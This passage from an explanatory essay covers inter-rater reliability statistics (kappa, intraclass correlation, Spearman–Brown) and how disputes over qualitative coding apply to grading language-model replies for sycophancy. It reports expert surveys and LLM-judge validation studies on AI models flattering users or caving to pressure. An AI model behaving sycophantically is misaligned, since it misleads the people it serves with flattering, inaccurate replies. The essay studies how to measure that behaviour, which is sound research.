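| Passages with matching labels | 80 | 96 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 39% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Kappa has risen from a value that permits only tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's scale to one that almost any journal would accept, although neither coder has changed their reading of any passage. But the study can no longer show whether owners felt supported or buttered up. The new code's name is also wrong for some of its passages, since an owner who felt buttered up may have disliked the tone.

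Merging codes is sometimes harmless. McDonald and colleagues could have merged "partial" and "exclude" without harm, because they treated papers with either label the same way. Whether a merger does harm depends on what the researchers need to find out, which kappa does not take into account. Researchers are strongly tempted to merge codes because, as Shaffer and Ruis note, people find it notoriously hard to agree on very specific ones. Shaffer and Ruis advise starting with broad codes and subdividing them later. This advice is practical, but a team that needs a high kappa to publish has a good reason not to subdivide.

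Repeated testing can also produce a high kappa by luck. Suppose Mina and Joel's true kappa for a code is 0.70, the code applies to about half the passages, and they need 0.80 on a test of 80 passages. To pass, they can disagree on no more than about eight passages, which has a roughly 13% chance of happening. If they revise the definition after each failure without improving their agreement, and then test again on fresh passages, they have about an even chance of passing at least once in five rounds. Shaffer and Ruis add a significance test that limits the chance of a false pass to, say, 5%. But that limit applies to each round, so the chance over five rounds could still reach 23%. Readers need to know how many rounds took place and what changed between them, as well as the final kappa.

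### How often researchers report agreement

McDonald and colleagues studied human–computer interaction (HCI), a field in which engineers, psychologists and ethnographers review one another's papers. They randomly sampled 650 papers from two of its main conferences, CHI and CSCW (computer-supported cooperative work), for 2016 to 2018. Of the 650, 261 relied mainly on qualitative methods, and 251 of these described how the researchers analysed their data.

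Of the 251 papers, 32 reported inter-rater reliability. McDonald and colleagues' abstract gives this as around one in nine, but it is about one in eight (12.7%). Seventeen of the 32 used Cohen's kappa, and six gave only a percentage with no correction for chance. Far more papers, 139, described some process of reaching agreement, such as weekly meetings to discuss codes. Eighty-five papers did not report a reliability statistic, a process of agreement or the number of coders.

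The rate of reporting inter-rater reliability varied with the kind of work. It was 10 of the 27 papers that mentioned a codebook, 16 of 179 interview studies, and none of the 13 papers that described their method as ethnographic. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers used the statistic where it fitted their method. But McDonald and colleagues also found six papers that cited grounded theory and still reported the statistic. Grounded theorists develop a theory while still collecting data, and their codes are interim notes they expect to replace. According to McDonald and colleagues, none of the method's founding texts calls for inter-rater reliability.

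McDonald and colleagues recommend measuring agreement when several people each code a different part of a large data set, when coders apply categories fixed in advance, and when the findings depend on counts, such as the claim that one topic came up three times as often as another. They also recommend it when other researchers may want to reuse the codebook, and to guard against researchers finding what they hoped to find. People who grade model replies with a rubric usually meet several of these conditions, since they apply fixed categories and report the result as a rate.

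McDonald and colleagues consider an agreement statistic pointless when the codes are only a step towards a theory, or when a single ethnographer has spent years in a place and nobody else could interpret the notes. They also consider it unnecessary when coding is easy, and say that a yes-or-no code probably needs only one coder. The advice about yes-or-no codes is too broad. Whether a paper mentions kappa and whether a reply is sycophantic are both yes-or-no questions, but the second takes far more judgement. Their own rule, that agreement matters more as coding requires more interpretation, is a better guide than the number of labels.

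Some qualitative researchers think that seeking agreement can do harm when a study is meant to challenge the usual categories or bring out views those categories omit. If one coder shares the interviewees' background and hears something the others miss, pressure to agree will tend to remove that observation.

McDonald and colleagues also report that one team presented a disappointing kappa of 0.54 as a sign that its codebook was meaningful but left room for subjectivity. That could be true, but if researchers can read a low kappa as healthy subjectivity and a high one as rigour, no result could count against the codebook. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers choose and justify a target before they start.

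Researchers have since come to cite their paper to defend their own methods. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined 919 publications from the Association for Computing Machinery that refer to it, and read some of the CHI and CSCW papers closely. They found that researchers repeatedly combined a commitment to interpretation with expectations about coding, agreement and validation that come from measurement. Many qualitative researchers now include a statement of their own background and standpoint as an alternative, but McDonald and Seberger think this has fared little better and warn that it can become another routine. They would prefer researchers to explain how they arrived at their understanding of the material.

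### The dispute over second coders

Krippendorff makes the basic case for agreement in a passage that McDonald and colleagues quote, arguing that the result of a reliable procedure depends on the material and not on the conditions in which someone applies it. If the code for a passage depends on who read it, the codes partly reflect which coder read which passage. O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge that the practice is controversial but argue that it makes coding more systematic and easier to communicate. To get someone else to apply a code, a coder must put into words what would otherwise remain a hunch. Large projects also have a practical need for agreement. MacPhail, Khoza and colleagues (2016), in *Process guidelines for establishing Intercoder Reliability in qualitative studies*, worked on an HIV prevention trial for young women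 in South Africa, with several rounds of data collection. They report that the effort to improve reliability was useful to the analysis.

The best-known criticism is a 1997 editorial by Janice Morse, a nursing researcher, called "Perfectly healthy, but dead: The myth of inter-rater reliability". Morse regards a coding system and a second coder as essential when interviewers ask everyone the same questions in the same order. She objects to checking agreement on unstructured interviews, in which people tell their stories in their own way and the interviewer's questions change as the study goes on. She argues that the meaning of a passage in these interviews depends on everything the researcher has heard so far, so a second coder who sees only an extract cannot know it.

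Suppose Mina has done all the interviews, and a baker tells her the chatbot was "very nice" about his plans. An hour earlier he said the same of a landlord who cheated him, so Mina codes the passage as "flattered". Joel, who has only the extract, codes it as "encouraged". Mina is probably right, but the disagreement lowers kappa like any other, and the easiest way for her to raise kappa is to ignore what she learned from the interviews. This is why Morse thinks a second coder makes the analysis of such interviews superficial.

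Shaffer and Ruis answer that whenever a coder relies on context, she is pointing to evidence elsewhere in the data, and in principle she can write a code for that evidence too. Mina could show Joel the remark about the landlord. If he then agreed with her, her reading would have survived a check, and if she could find nothing to show him, he would have reason to doubt it. This is practical for the baker, but doing it for everything Mina picked up in 60 interviews would be a huge job. Morse's criticism therefore applies mainly to the usual practice of giving a second coder a sample of extracts. Morse still wants research to meet standards. In *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research*, Morse, Barrett and colleagues (2002) keep the words "reliability" and "validity" but make researchers responsible for securing both during the study, instead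 of leaving outside reviewers to judge them afterwards.

In *One size fits all*, Braun and Clarke make a more radical objection, which would hold even if Joel had sat through every interview. The two psychologists developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in qualitative data. In their version, which they call reflexive, researchers use their own experience to help interpret the data. They cite a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong in which a researcher drew on his memories of employing such workers and of being a junior nurse to think about what the participants left unsaid. A second researcher with different memories would have noticed different things. Braun and Clarke see no reason to call either reading an error, so a second coder would have nothing to check. They call demonstrating coding reliability in this kind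 of work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

Braun and Clarke do not say that every thematic analyst should think this way. They recognise a "coding reliability" tradition, in which it makes sense for independent coders to apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement. They also describe an intermediate group of methods that use a codebook to organise teamwork but do not usually judge quality by agreement. For template analysis, which belongs to this group, the University of Huddersfield's *Quality and reflexivity* suggests that researchers code a sample separately and then compare notes to revise their themes. Braun and Clarke object to reviewers who demand agreement statistics from everyone, and to researchers who mix the traditions without noticing that they conflict.

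A supporter of agreement can reply that interpretations can be wrong, and that readers need some protection against a researcher who sees flattery everywhere. Critics answer that readers can examine the interpretation themselves. According to *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026), which sets out a method for finding the topics speakers themselves raise, anyone with a command of ordinary language can see whether a passage shows what the analyst claims, without special training. In *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (2024), Crabtree goes further and argues that measurement does nothing to establish a qualitative study's validity, because it is unconnected to the social relationships through which the researcher gained the knowledge. The argument continues in *Author's response to commentaries on H is for Human* (April 2026), where Crabtree replies to seven commentaries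 on the article.

Letting readers judge the passages works only for some claims. If Mina prints what the baker said about the chatbot and the landlord, a reader can decide whether her interpretation is convincing, and Joel's kappa would add little. If she writes that 40% of the owners felt flattered, the printed passages are not enough, because she chose them and the reader has not seen the rest. The reader has to rely on how she coded hundreds of passages, and would want to know whether someone else would have reached a similar percentage. Braun and Clarke's defence of interpretation does not apply to a count like this.

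### Six researchers and one transcript

Much of this dispute is about what would happen if several analysts worked on the same material. Armstrong and colleagues (1997) tested this in *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, and said that no empirical qualitative study had formally examined the question before. They asked six researchers to identify the themes in one transcript of a focus group, a group discussion that a researcher organises around a topic. The researchers closely agreed on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

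Six analysts reading a discussion among Mina's business owners might all notice that the owners talk about praise, money and their fear of looking foolish. But one analyst might organise these under the theme of trust in machines and another under the loneliness of running a business, and their studies would then differ.

Armstrong and colleagues' result gives some support to each side. The six analysts found much the same basic themes, which would be unlikely if interpretation depended entirely on the interpreter. But they organised those themes differently, which would be surprising if the themes and their organisation were simply there to be found. The evidence is limited to one transcript and six analysts, and agreement might be quite different for another discussion or for analysts from other backgrounds.

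### Following a codebook and finding a category

People take a high kappa to mean either that others could follow the codebook and get similar labels, or that the codes pick out something that is really in the data. Clarke, Sushil and colleagues (2023) lean towards the second, stronger conclusion in *Developing Shared Ways of Seeing Data*, where they describe intercoder agreement as a check on internal validity and connect it with how adequately an analysis describes its subject.

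Shaffer and Ruis also come close to it. They say that a code has no single correct meaning, but they picture each coder's understanding as the centre of a circle that shrinks as kappa rises, and they place the code's likely meaning where the circles overlap. High agreement would then leave little uncertainty about the meaning. This would be reasonable if the coders had reached their understandings separately, but Mina and Joel agree because they wrote the codebook together and then spent several rounds removing their differences. They would agree even if the understanding they share were wrong.

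The codebook cycle tests only the weaker conclusion, because it keeps the codebook fixed and changes the coder. A high kappa therefore shows that changing the coder makes little difference. To learn whether a category exists independently of the codebook, researchers would have to change the codebook or do without one. Armstrong and colleagues came nearer to this by asking six researchers to find the themes for themselves, and their agreement did not extend to how the themes fitted together. If all six had started from a codebook that one of them had written, they would probably have agreed on that too, and the resulting kappa would not have shown that the other five would have organised the material differently.

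Even the weaker conclusion depends on who did the coding. Halpin, in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, distinguishes consistency within the team that wrote a codebook from results that an outside team could reproduce. He argues that a team interested only in its own consistency should not use agreement statistics at all, because the statistics create an illusion of rigour. This seems too strict for Mina and Joel, who need to know whether they can divide up the remaining passages. But they have spent weeks discussing what "flattered" means, and may not have written down much of what they settled. To find out whether the written codebook is enough, they would have to give it to two people who had never discussed it with them.

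## What disagreement between raters can mean

A kappa of 0.5 doesn't show why the raters disagreed, and the right response depends on the reason. If two people graded the candle-shop reply differently because one of them was tired, the researcher should ask them to grade it again, but regrading won't resolve the disagreement if they define sycophancy differently.

Raters may disagree because one of them made a careless mistake, because they use the scale differently, because the reply supports more than one label, or because they define the behaviour differently. A single label from each rater for each reply is rarely enough to tell these causes apart, so researchers usually have to collect more data.

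### Telling the causes apart

A researcher can detect lapses of attention by asking the same people to grade the same replies again. Suppose Rosa and Tom each label 200 replies for sycophancy, then label them again a month later in a different order. Each changes 10% of their own labels, and they disagree with each other on 30%. If slips were the only cause and they were equally careless, Rosa would disagree with Tom about as often as with her earlier self, on 10% of the replies. Disagreement on 30% implies that they hold different settled views on about a quarter of the replies.

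Having raters label the same replies twice is an imperfect way to detect slips. Raters who remember their first labels will look more consistent than they are. A rater may also change a label because the reply is a close call. Those changes will cluster on certain replies, whereas slips should turn up on easy replies too.

LLM judges need to be tested by scoring the same material twice, as much as human raters do. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges had low reliability across runs, and that in the worst case their ratings were almost arbitrary. Running a judge twice is inexpensive, and the first score can't affect the second unless someone supplies it to the judge.

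Raters who use the scale differently will have different averages. If Rosa's scores average 5 out of 7 and Tom's average 3 on the same replies, but both put the replies in the same order, they agree about which replies are worse and differ in how harshly they mark. With yes-or-no labels, one rater says yes to every reply the other does, and to more. Tom might say yes to 30 replies, and Rosa to the same 30 and 50 others. The comparison is fair only if both graded the same replies, or if the researcher assigned replies to them at random.

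A difference in strictness between raters is a minor problem when the researcher only wants to rank replies, because subtracting each rater's average removes it. It is more serious when the labels are yes or no. Sycophancy in Cheng and colleagues' sense involves excessive face-saving, so how much a rater considers excessive is part of what that rater means by the term.

Some replies fit more than one label, but a rater who notices this still has to pick one if the form allows only one. Tom may think that "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic" are both fair descriptions of the candle-shop reply and choose the second to give the model the benefit of the doubt. His answer then looks the same as that of a rater who thought the reply was clearly not sycophantic. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by letting raters tick every label they consider reasonable.

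When raters hold different definitions, they disagree more on some types of item than others. Suppose 100 of the 200 replies respond to a false factual claim and the other 100 to a request for personal advice. Rosa and Tom agree on 95 of the factual replies but only 55 of the advice replies, and Rosa says yes to 43 of the 45 disputed advice replies. Carelessness would have caused errors in the factual labels too, and if Rosa were stricter in general, she would have said yes more often than Tom in both groups. The most likely explanation is that Rosa counts warmth as sycophancy and Tom does not. A single kappa for all 200 replies would hide this pattern.

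### The reliability of one rater and of an average

For scores on a scale, the intraclass correlation helps to separate some of these causes. It divides the variation in the scores into three parts. One part comes from real differences between the items, one from some raters scoring higher than others overall, and the rest from everything else, including lapses and disputes about particular items. The intraclass correlation for one rater is the first part as a share of the total:

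reliability of one rater = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

When k raters score every item and the researcher averages their scores, differences between raters partly cancel out. The variation from raters and from the rest shrinks by a factor of k, while the variation between items stays the same:

reliability of an average = V(items) / [V(items) + (V(raters) + V(rest)) / k]

Suppose Rosa scores five replies 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and Tom scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The variance between items is 2.5, the variance between raters is 2, and the residual variance is 0. The reliability of one rater's scores is 2.5 / 4.5, or 0.56, and the reliability of the two raters' average scores is 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71.

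James lists six versions of the statistic. Some measure consistency instead of absolute agreement, so they leave V(raters) out of the calculation. Rosa and Tom score a perfect 1 on these versions. A large gap between the consistency and agreement figures therefore suggests that the raters rank items alike but use the scale differently. When authors report "an ICC of 0.7" without naming the version, readers cannot tell whether harsh and lenient marking counted as disagreement, or whether the figure describes one rater or a whole panel.

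The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that connects the two reliabilities. If r is the reliability of one rater, then

reliability of an average of k raters = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The Spearman–Brown formula is the second formula above, rewritten. If the total variance is 1, the items contribute r and everything else contributes 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves r unchanged and reduces the rest to (1 − r)/k. Multiplying the top and bottom of r / [r + (1 − r)/k] by k gives the usual form. The formula assumes that each rater's errors are unrelated to the others', because averaging does not cancel a mistake that every rater makes.

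If a single rater's reliability, r, is above zero, the formula implies that the reliability of the average approaches 1 as the panel grows. Even if r were only 0.05, the average of 106 such raters would have a reliability of about 0.85.

### A survey of 106 experts

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and also asked researchers which behaviours they consider sycophantic. They contacted the reviewed papers' authors and people who had published on related subjects such as preference learning, and asked respondents to suggest others. Of the 106 experts who took part, 47 had written at least one of the reviewed papers. Most worked in universities (84%), and about two-thirds worked in the United States.

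Each expert rated 24 short descriptions of model behaviour from −3 ("highly non-sycophantic") to +3 ("highly sycophantic"), with 0 as neutral. Some descriptions covered clear sycophancy, such as abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Others covered borderline behaviour, such as mirroring the user's writing style, or behaviour that seems the opposite of sycophancy, such as correcting the user's errors.

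On a seven-point scale, 94.3% of the experts agreed at least slightly that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, and the average rating was 6.21. Most also agreed that training on human preferences is its main cause (88.7%) and that users prefer sycophantic replies (74.5%).

The experts agreed much less about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184 (95% confidence interval 0.117 to 0.312), and that of the average across all 106 experts was 0.960.

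Both figures describe the same data. The means and standard deviations that Ye and colleagues publish for each behaviour imply a variance of about 0.54 between behaviours and about 2.41 between experts rating the same behaviour. The reliability of one expert's ratings is therefore 0.54 / (0.54 + 2.41), or 0.18. Averaging over 106 experts divides the 2.41 by 106, which gives 0.02, so the reliability of the average is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02), or 0.96. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result, since 106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) is 0.96.

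The formula also gives a reliability of about 0.40 for the average rating of three experts, a common number for making gold labels. Two such panels, drawn from the same pool of experts, could easily rank the behaviours in different orders. A reliability of 0.80 would take about 18 experts, but the confidence interval for a single expert's reliability is wide, so the true number could be anywhere from 9 to 31.

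James notes that single-rater reliability often understates how stable averaged labels are, and mentions Wong and Paritosh's proposal to report "k-rater reliability" instead. This is reasonable for a team that will publish only averaged labels. But the single-rater figure is better for judging whether researchers share a concept, because averaging removes the differences between them.

### How reverse-coding lowered the figures

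Ye and colleagues reversed the scores for behaviours they considered non-sycophantic, so that a higher number always meant a judgement in the expected direction. For example, a rating of −2 for correcting the user's errors became +2. They state that they ran every analysis on the reversed scores, and the published means and standard deviations give 0.184 only when the scores are reversed.

The choice affects the result because the intraclass correlation is a share of variance, so it falls when the items resemble one another. On the original scale, experts rated unwarranted praise +1.74 on average and correcting errors −1.10, nearly three points apart. After the reversal, the averages are +1.74 and +1.10, so the calculation loses most of the evidence that the experts distinguished these behaviours quite well.

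Undoing the score reversal more than doubles the variance between behaviours, from 0.54 to about 1.19. The reliability of one expert rises to about 0.33, and that of the full average to 0.98. The average of three experts would then have a reliability of about 0.60, and about eight experts would be enough for 0.80. Leaving out the nine reversed items has nearly the same effect, with a reliability of about 0.31 for one expert on the other 15 behaviours.

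The figure of 0.184 therefore exaggerates the disagreement if it is taken to measure how well a single expert can tell sycophantic behaviour from its opposite. The corrected value is still low. James says psychological and medical researchers often want an intraclass correlation above 0.75. No treatment of the reversed items brings the value for a single expert close to that.

### Positions and persons

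Ratings in the survey varied most clearly with what the model was responding to. Ye and colleagues distinguish behaviour directed at the user's *position*, such as a factual claim or an opinion, from behaviour directed at the user as a *person*, such as praise for their intelligence or comfort for hurt feelings. They also distinguish explicit behaviour from implicit behaviour, which works through tone, framing or omission. The average ratings after reverse-coding were as follows.

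| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed at the user's position | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Directed at the user as a person | 1.15 | 0.14 |

Experts regarded position-directed behaviour as sycophantic whether or not it was open. Shifting to match the user's side in a personal conflict scored 1.34, and presenting the user's interpretation of a subjective matter without plausible alternatives scored 1.11. For person-directed behaviour, openness made a large difference. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deferential language scored 0.21 and omitting feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored 0.39.

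When Ye and colleagues reduced each rating to "sycophantic" or "not", their model predicted that about 73% of judgements would call position-directed behaviour sycophantic, whether it was explicit or implicit. For person-directed behaviour, the model predicted 72% if explicit and 38% if implicit. The statistical support for this pattern is moderate. The difference in the effect of explicitness between the two kinds of behaviour had a p-value of 0.025 in the main analysis, but was not significant (p = 0.108) when they treated every negative rating as neutral.

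If the candle-shop reply flatters at all, it does so by putting the bad news gently, which is the kind of flattery experts were least willing to call sycophantic. Most of these experts did not count gentle phrasing as sycophancy, but a large minority did, so a rubric that either includes or excludes it will contradict many of them.

### Which kind of disagreement the survey found

The combination of a reliable average and unreliable individual raters is not itself evidence that sycophancy is a fragmented construct, although Ye and colleagues argue that it is. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 106 raters whose individual reliability is 0.184 will have a reliability of 0.960, whatever the reason for the low individual figure. The experts could have produced the same two numbers by sharing one definition and applying it carelessly.

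Nobody rated the behaviours twice, so we cannot tell from the survey how much of the disagreement came from slips, though some probably came from slips or confusion about the scale. Ratings for "corrects errors in the user's input" had a standard deviation of 2.11, compared with the 2.0 expected if people chose among the seven points at random. Hardly any published definition counts correcting the user as sycophantic, so at least a few experts seem to have misread the item or the scale. Five participants said afterwards that they had been unsure what the negative end meant. Ye and colleagues say that their main findings hold however they treat those five.

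Differences between groups of researchers are better evidence that raters were using different definitions. Researchers who study AI from a social or psychological angle gave higher ratings than the others for all four types of behaviour (explicit or implicit, and directed at a position or a person), although the difference for explicit person-directed behaviour fell just short of significance. This is what one would expect if they had a lower threshold for using the word. Researchers working on ethics and philosophy rated explicit behaviour about half a point higher than the rest but did not differ significantly on implicit behaviour. That looks more like a disagreement about what the concept covers. The ethics group had only 21 members, many respondents belonged to more than one group, and Ye and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these comparisons.

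They also tested whether all 24 ratings could reflect a single underlying quality, with each expert seeing more or less of it. This model fitted badly. A model with separate qualities for position-directed and person-directed behaviour fitted better, so an expert's rating of one person-directed behaviour partly predicted that expert's ratings of the others. Separating explicit from implicit behaviour did not improve the fit. Even the better model fell well below the usual standards, though a good fit was unlikely because the survey items had been chosen to cover a wide range of behaviour. The results suggest that the experts held different definitions but do not show what those definitions were.

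### Why a stable average is not an agreed definition

A reliability of 0.96 means that the average ratings from another 106 experts from the same pool would put the 24 behaviours in almost the same order. The experts in either group could still disagree with one another.

Suppose 60 experts give +2 to the item about leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings, because the user misses something they need to know, and 46 give it −2, because tact is not flattery. The average is 0.26, just above neutral. A second survey would find about the same average if the two camps kept their relative sizes, even though nobody in either survey rated the behaviour neutral. The real ratings for this item averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 1.67, so they were not all close to neutral, but the published figures do not show whether there were two camps or a broad spread.

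A large national election poll can estimate a party's support to within a couple of points, and a second poll a week later can give the same result, even though voters disagree. Similarly, with 106 experts, the average rating for this item is accurate to about 0.3 either way, but that is the precision of one group of researchers' average opinion and doesn't show how closely they agree.

The average also depends on who belongs to the group. Almost three-quarters of the respondents described their work as sociotechnical, and these researchers consistently gave higher ratings than the others. A panel with more engineers might have produced an equally stable set of lower averages. If a company built a rubric around one set and a regulator built one around the other, both could cite a reliability above 0.95.

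### When a reply supports both labels

The standard way to validate an LLM judge is to compare its ratings with a majority vote. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to this method when the criteria allow more than one reasonable reading. It contrasts *forced choice*, in which a rater must select one label, with a *response set*, in which the rater selects every label that could reasonably apply.

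An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out a model of how a rater's opinion turns into a recorded label. It begins with the response set that the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. The rater may then slip and endorse a different set. Finally, if the form allows only one label, the rater has to pick one from the set. In matrix notation,

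O = F × (E × θ)

where θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set, E contains the probabilities of slipping from one set to another, F contains the probabilities of picking each label from each set, and O lists the resulting shares of forced choices.

Suppose 30% of a large group of raters think only "sycophantic" fits the candle-shop reply, 30% think only "not sycophantic" fits, and 40% think both are reasonable. One in ten of the first group mistakenly endorses only "not sycophantic", so the shares become 27%, 33% and 40%. The form requires one label, and a quarter of the raters who accept both pick "sycophantic". The recorded labels are then 37% "sycophantic" and 63% "not sycophantic".

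A researcher who sees only the last two figures cannot tell whether any raters thought both labels fitted. A group in which 37% thought only "sycophantic" fitted and 63% thought only "not sycophantic" did would produce the same labels. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only when the form has an option for every possible set. They call a form without enough options *underspecified*. A yes-or-no question is underspecified because it has two options for three possible opinions. Adding a third option, with instructions to use it whenever both labels are reasonable, would fix this.

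In this example the majority vote is "not sycophantic", although 67% of the group would have ticked "sycophantic" as a reasonable label. Response sets also distinguish an ambiguous reply from a disputed definition. If most raters tick both labels, they agree that the reply could go either way. If half tick only one label and half tick only the other, each side thinks the other is wrong, and the cause is more likely to be a difference in their definitions.

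### How validation can select the wrong judge

Requiring raters to choose one label can mislead researchers about which LLM judge to use, because people and models may choose opposite labels when both seem reasonable. Suppose a set of 100 replies contains 20 that are clearly sycophantic, 50 that clearly are not, and 30 for which people consider both labels reasonable but choose "not sycophantic" if they have to pick one. For those 30, Judge A accepts only "not sycophantic". Judge B accepts both labels, as people do, but picks "sycophantic" when it has to choose.

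| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled sycophantic by forced choice | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Forced choices that match people's | – | 100 | 70 |
| Response sets that match people's | – | 70 | 100 |
| Replies that could reasonably count as sycophantic | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Standard validation would give judge A a perfect score and select it. If the developer then used judge A to find every reply that people could reasonably call sycophantic, judge A would miss 30 of the 50. Judge B would have found all 50 if the developer had asked it for response sets.

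Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge selected using standard validation performed 31% worse than the judge selected using response sets. A team that has collected only forced choices cannot tell how large this gap is for its own judge.

The earlier version shows why with one dataset, Civil Comments, whose raters marked online comments for toxicity. The available data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody can tell how many raters who gave those labels would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for that share. As it rose, the best of five judges for deciding which comments to filter changed from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Mistral Small, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 still agreed most with the majority vote.

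Ordinary mistakes by human raters did less damage in their simulations. Such a mistake lowers the measured agreement of every judge, so it tends not to change their ranking, whereas a judge's habit of resolving doubtful cases one way affects that judge's score in particular. Mistakes did more harm when the researchers were estimating how common a behaviour was. Including a third option on the rating form also reduced the number of human ratings needed. Judges chosen with one rating per item on a fully specified form did as well as judges chosen with three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

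With response sets, a rater who wants to finish quickly can tick both labels for everything, and the result will look like ambiguity. The model also assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve doubtful cases in the same way, which would not be true if Tom were lenient and Rosa strict. Judge B is better only for certain purposes. A company that wants to count the replies that people call sycophantic when they have to decide should prefer judge A, because A gives the same count as those people do.

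### Keeping disagreement as data

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argue for keeping disagreement between raters, and call the idea of one correct label for every item a myth. In their work on medical texts, they asked many people which relation a sentence expressed, such as whether a drug treats a disease or causes it. The disagreements gave three clues that a majority vote would have discarded. When people disagreed mainly about a certain sentence, the sentence was probably unclear. When they kept confusing the same two relations, the categories probably overlapped. Someone who disagreed with everyone about everything was probably not paying attention.

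In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between raters that are not mistakes. She argues that researchers building language technology should take these differences into account when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. A practical first step is to publish every rater's labels, not only the result of a vote. Other researchers can then recalculate the agreement, look for groups of raters who label alike, or combine the labels differently. James takes a similar view, and cites work in which modelling raters individually improved what a system learned and preserved legitimate differences between them.

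The usual answer is that someone eventually has to decide, because a filter must either show a reply or block it, and each item in a table of results needs a category. Ye and colleagues faced this when they sorted their 70 papers into the eight cells of their taxonomy. Two of them coded the papers separately and reached a kappa of 0.652. They gave the disputed papers to Claude Sonnet 4.6, adopted its code where it matched one of theirs, and discussed the remaining cases. They report a kappa of 0.904 between Claude's codes and the final ones, but this is weak evidence that the final codes are right, since Claude's codes had settled most of the disputes.

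Researchers who need to make a decision can still preserve the disagreement between raters by keeping all the labels and choosing a cut-off when the decision comes. Guerdan and colleagues do this by treating the share of raters needed to flag an item as a matter of policy. A developer searching for early signs of sycophancy might flag a reply if three raters in ten object to it, while a court deciding on a penalty might want nine in ten.

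The cut-off can greatly change the reported rate. For example, ten people might judge whether each of 100 replies is sycophantic. Ten replies get ten yeses, 30 get four, and 60 get none. By majority vote, 10% of the replies are sycophantic. If three yeses are enough, the figure is 40%. If the researcher instead reports the average share of raters who said yes, it is 22%. All three figures accurately summarise the same labels, but a reader who sees only the first would not learn that the raters were divided on 30 replies.

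Keeping disagreement in the data costs money, because a few raters are not enough to show how opinion divides. If 40% of people would call a reply sycophantic, the majority of a three-person panel will call it sycophantic about 35% of the time. Researchers who want to know how opinion divides on each reply need many more raters, and they still have to screen out careless ratings, which would otherwise be published alongside real differences of opinion.

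Even a large panel won't produce a useful percentage if the raters mean different things by "sycophantic". If 40% of raters call the candle-shop reply sycophantic because it is warm, and 60% say it is not because it contains nothing false, the 40% mostly reflects who was on the panel. Asking two more specific questions would help more than adding raters. The first is whether the reply leaves the user with a false belief about the business, and the second is whether it softens criticism to spare the user's feelings. Rosa and Tom might agree on both answers and still disagree about which behaviour makes a reply sycophantic.

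## Human grading of sycophancy

When three people grade a model's replies for sycophancy and report a kappa, they are doing much the same thing as Mina and Joel did with their interviews. They separately apply written categories to text, compare the results and calculate agreement in the same way. But AI researchers get their categories, raters and material differently, and they usually want to draw larger conclusions.

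### What carries over from qualitative coding

Mina and Joel took their codes from the interviews, and would soon have dropped a code that fitted nothing the owners said. Sycophancy researchers usually start with a definition and then write or choose replies to grade with it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) tested a new definition on 48 synthetic exchanges. The researchers planned 14 of these as clear sycophancy, 10 as harmless agreement, 6 as ambiguous, and the rest as various kinds of non-sycophantic reply. Agreement among graders would show that they can recognise what the researchers had in mind, but not that the definition fits real conversations with chatbots, because the set contained none.

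The raters also differ, since Mina and Joel coded the remaining passages themselves, whereas in AI studies an LLM judge usually takes over. Comparisons between the judge and people can favour the judge. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, the judge's kappa of 0.75 measures its agreement with the median of three annotators, while the humans' 0.60 measures agreement between individual annotators. A median is steadier than one person's score. In leave-one-out comparisons, which show how much individual annotators vary, the humans ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, so the judge was only slightly above the highest human result.

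Mina and Joel coded whatever their interviewees said, whereas people who study sycophancy choose material likely to elicit it. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, if a particular test model failed only one, kept that one. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, adapted ten requests for advice from forum posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. These choices produce many positive cases, so the resulting kappa does not apply to ordinary conversations.

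Violations of a particular rule can still be rare in a set that contains a lot of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed 91.9% of the time on whether a model had broken the rule about updating its view when new evidence arrives. Their judge found no violations of that rule in 16 test runs, so the annotators were probably mostly agreeing that no violation had occurred. They agreed 75.7% of the time on the rule about resisting pressure, which was broken much more often.

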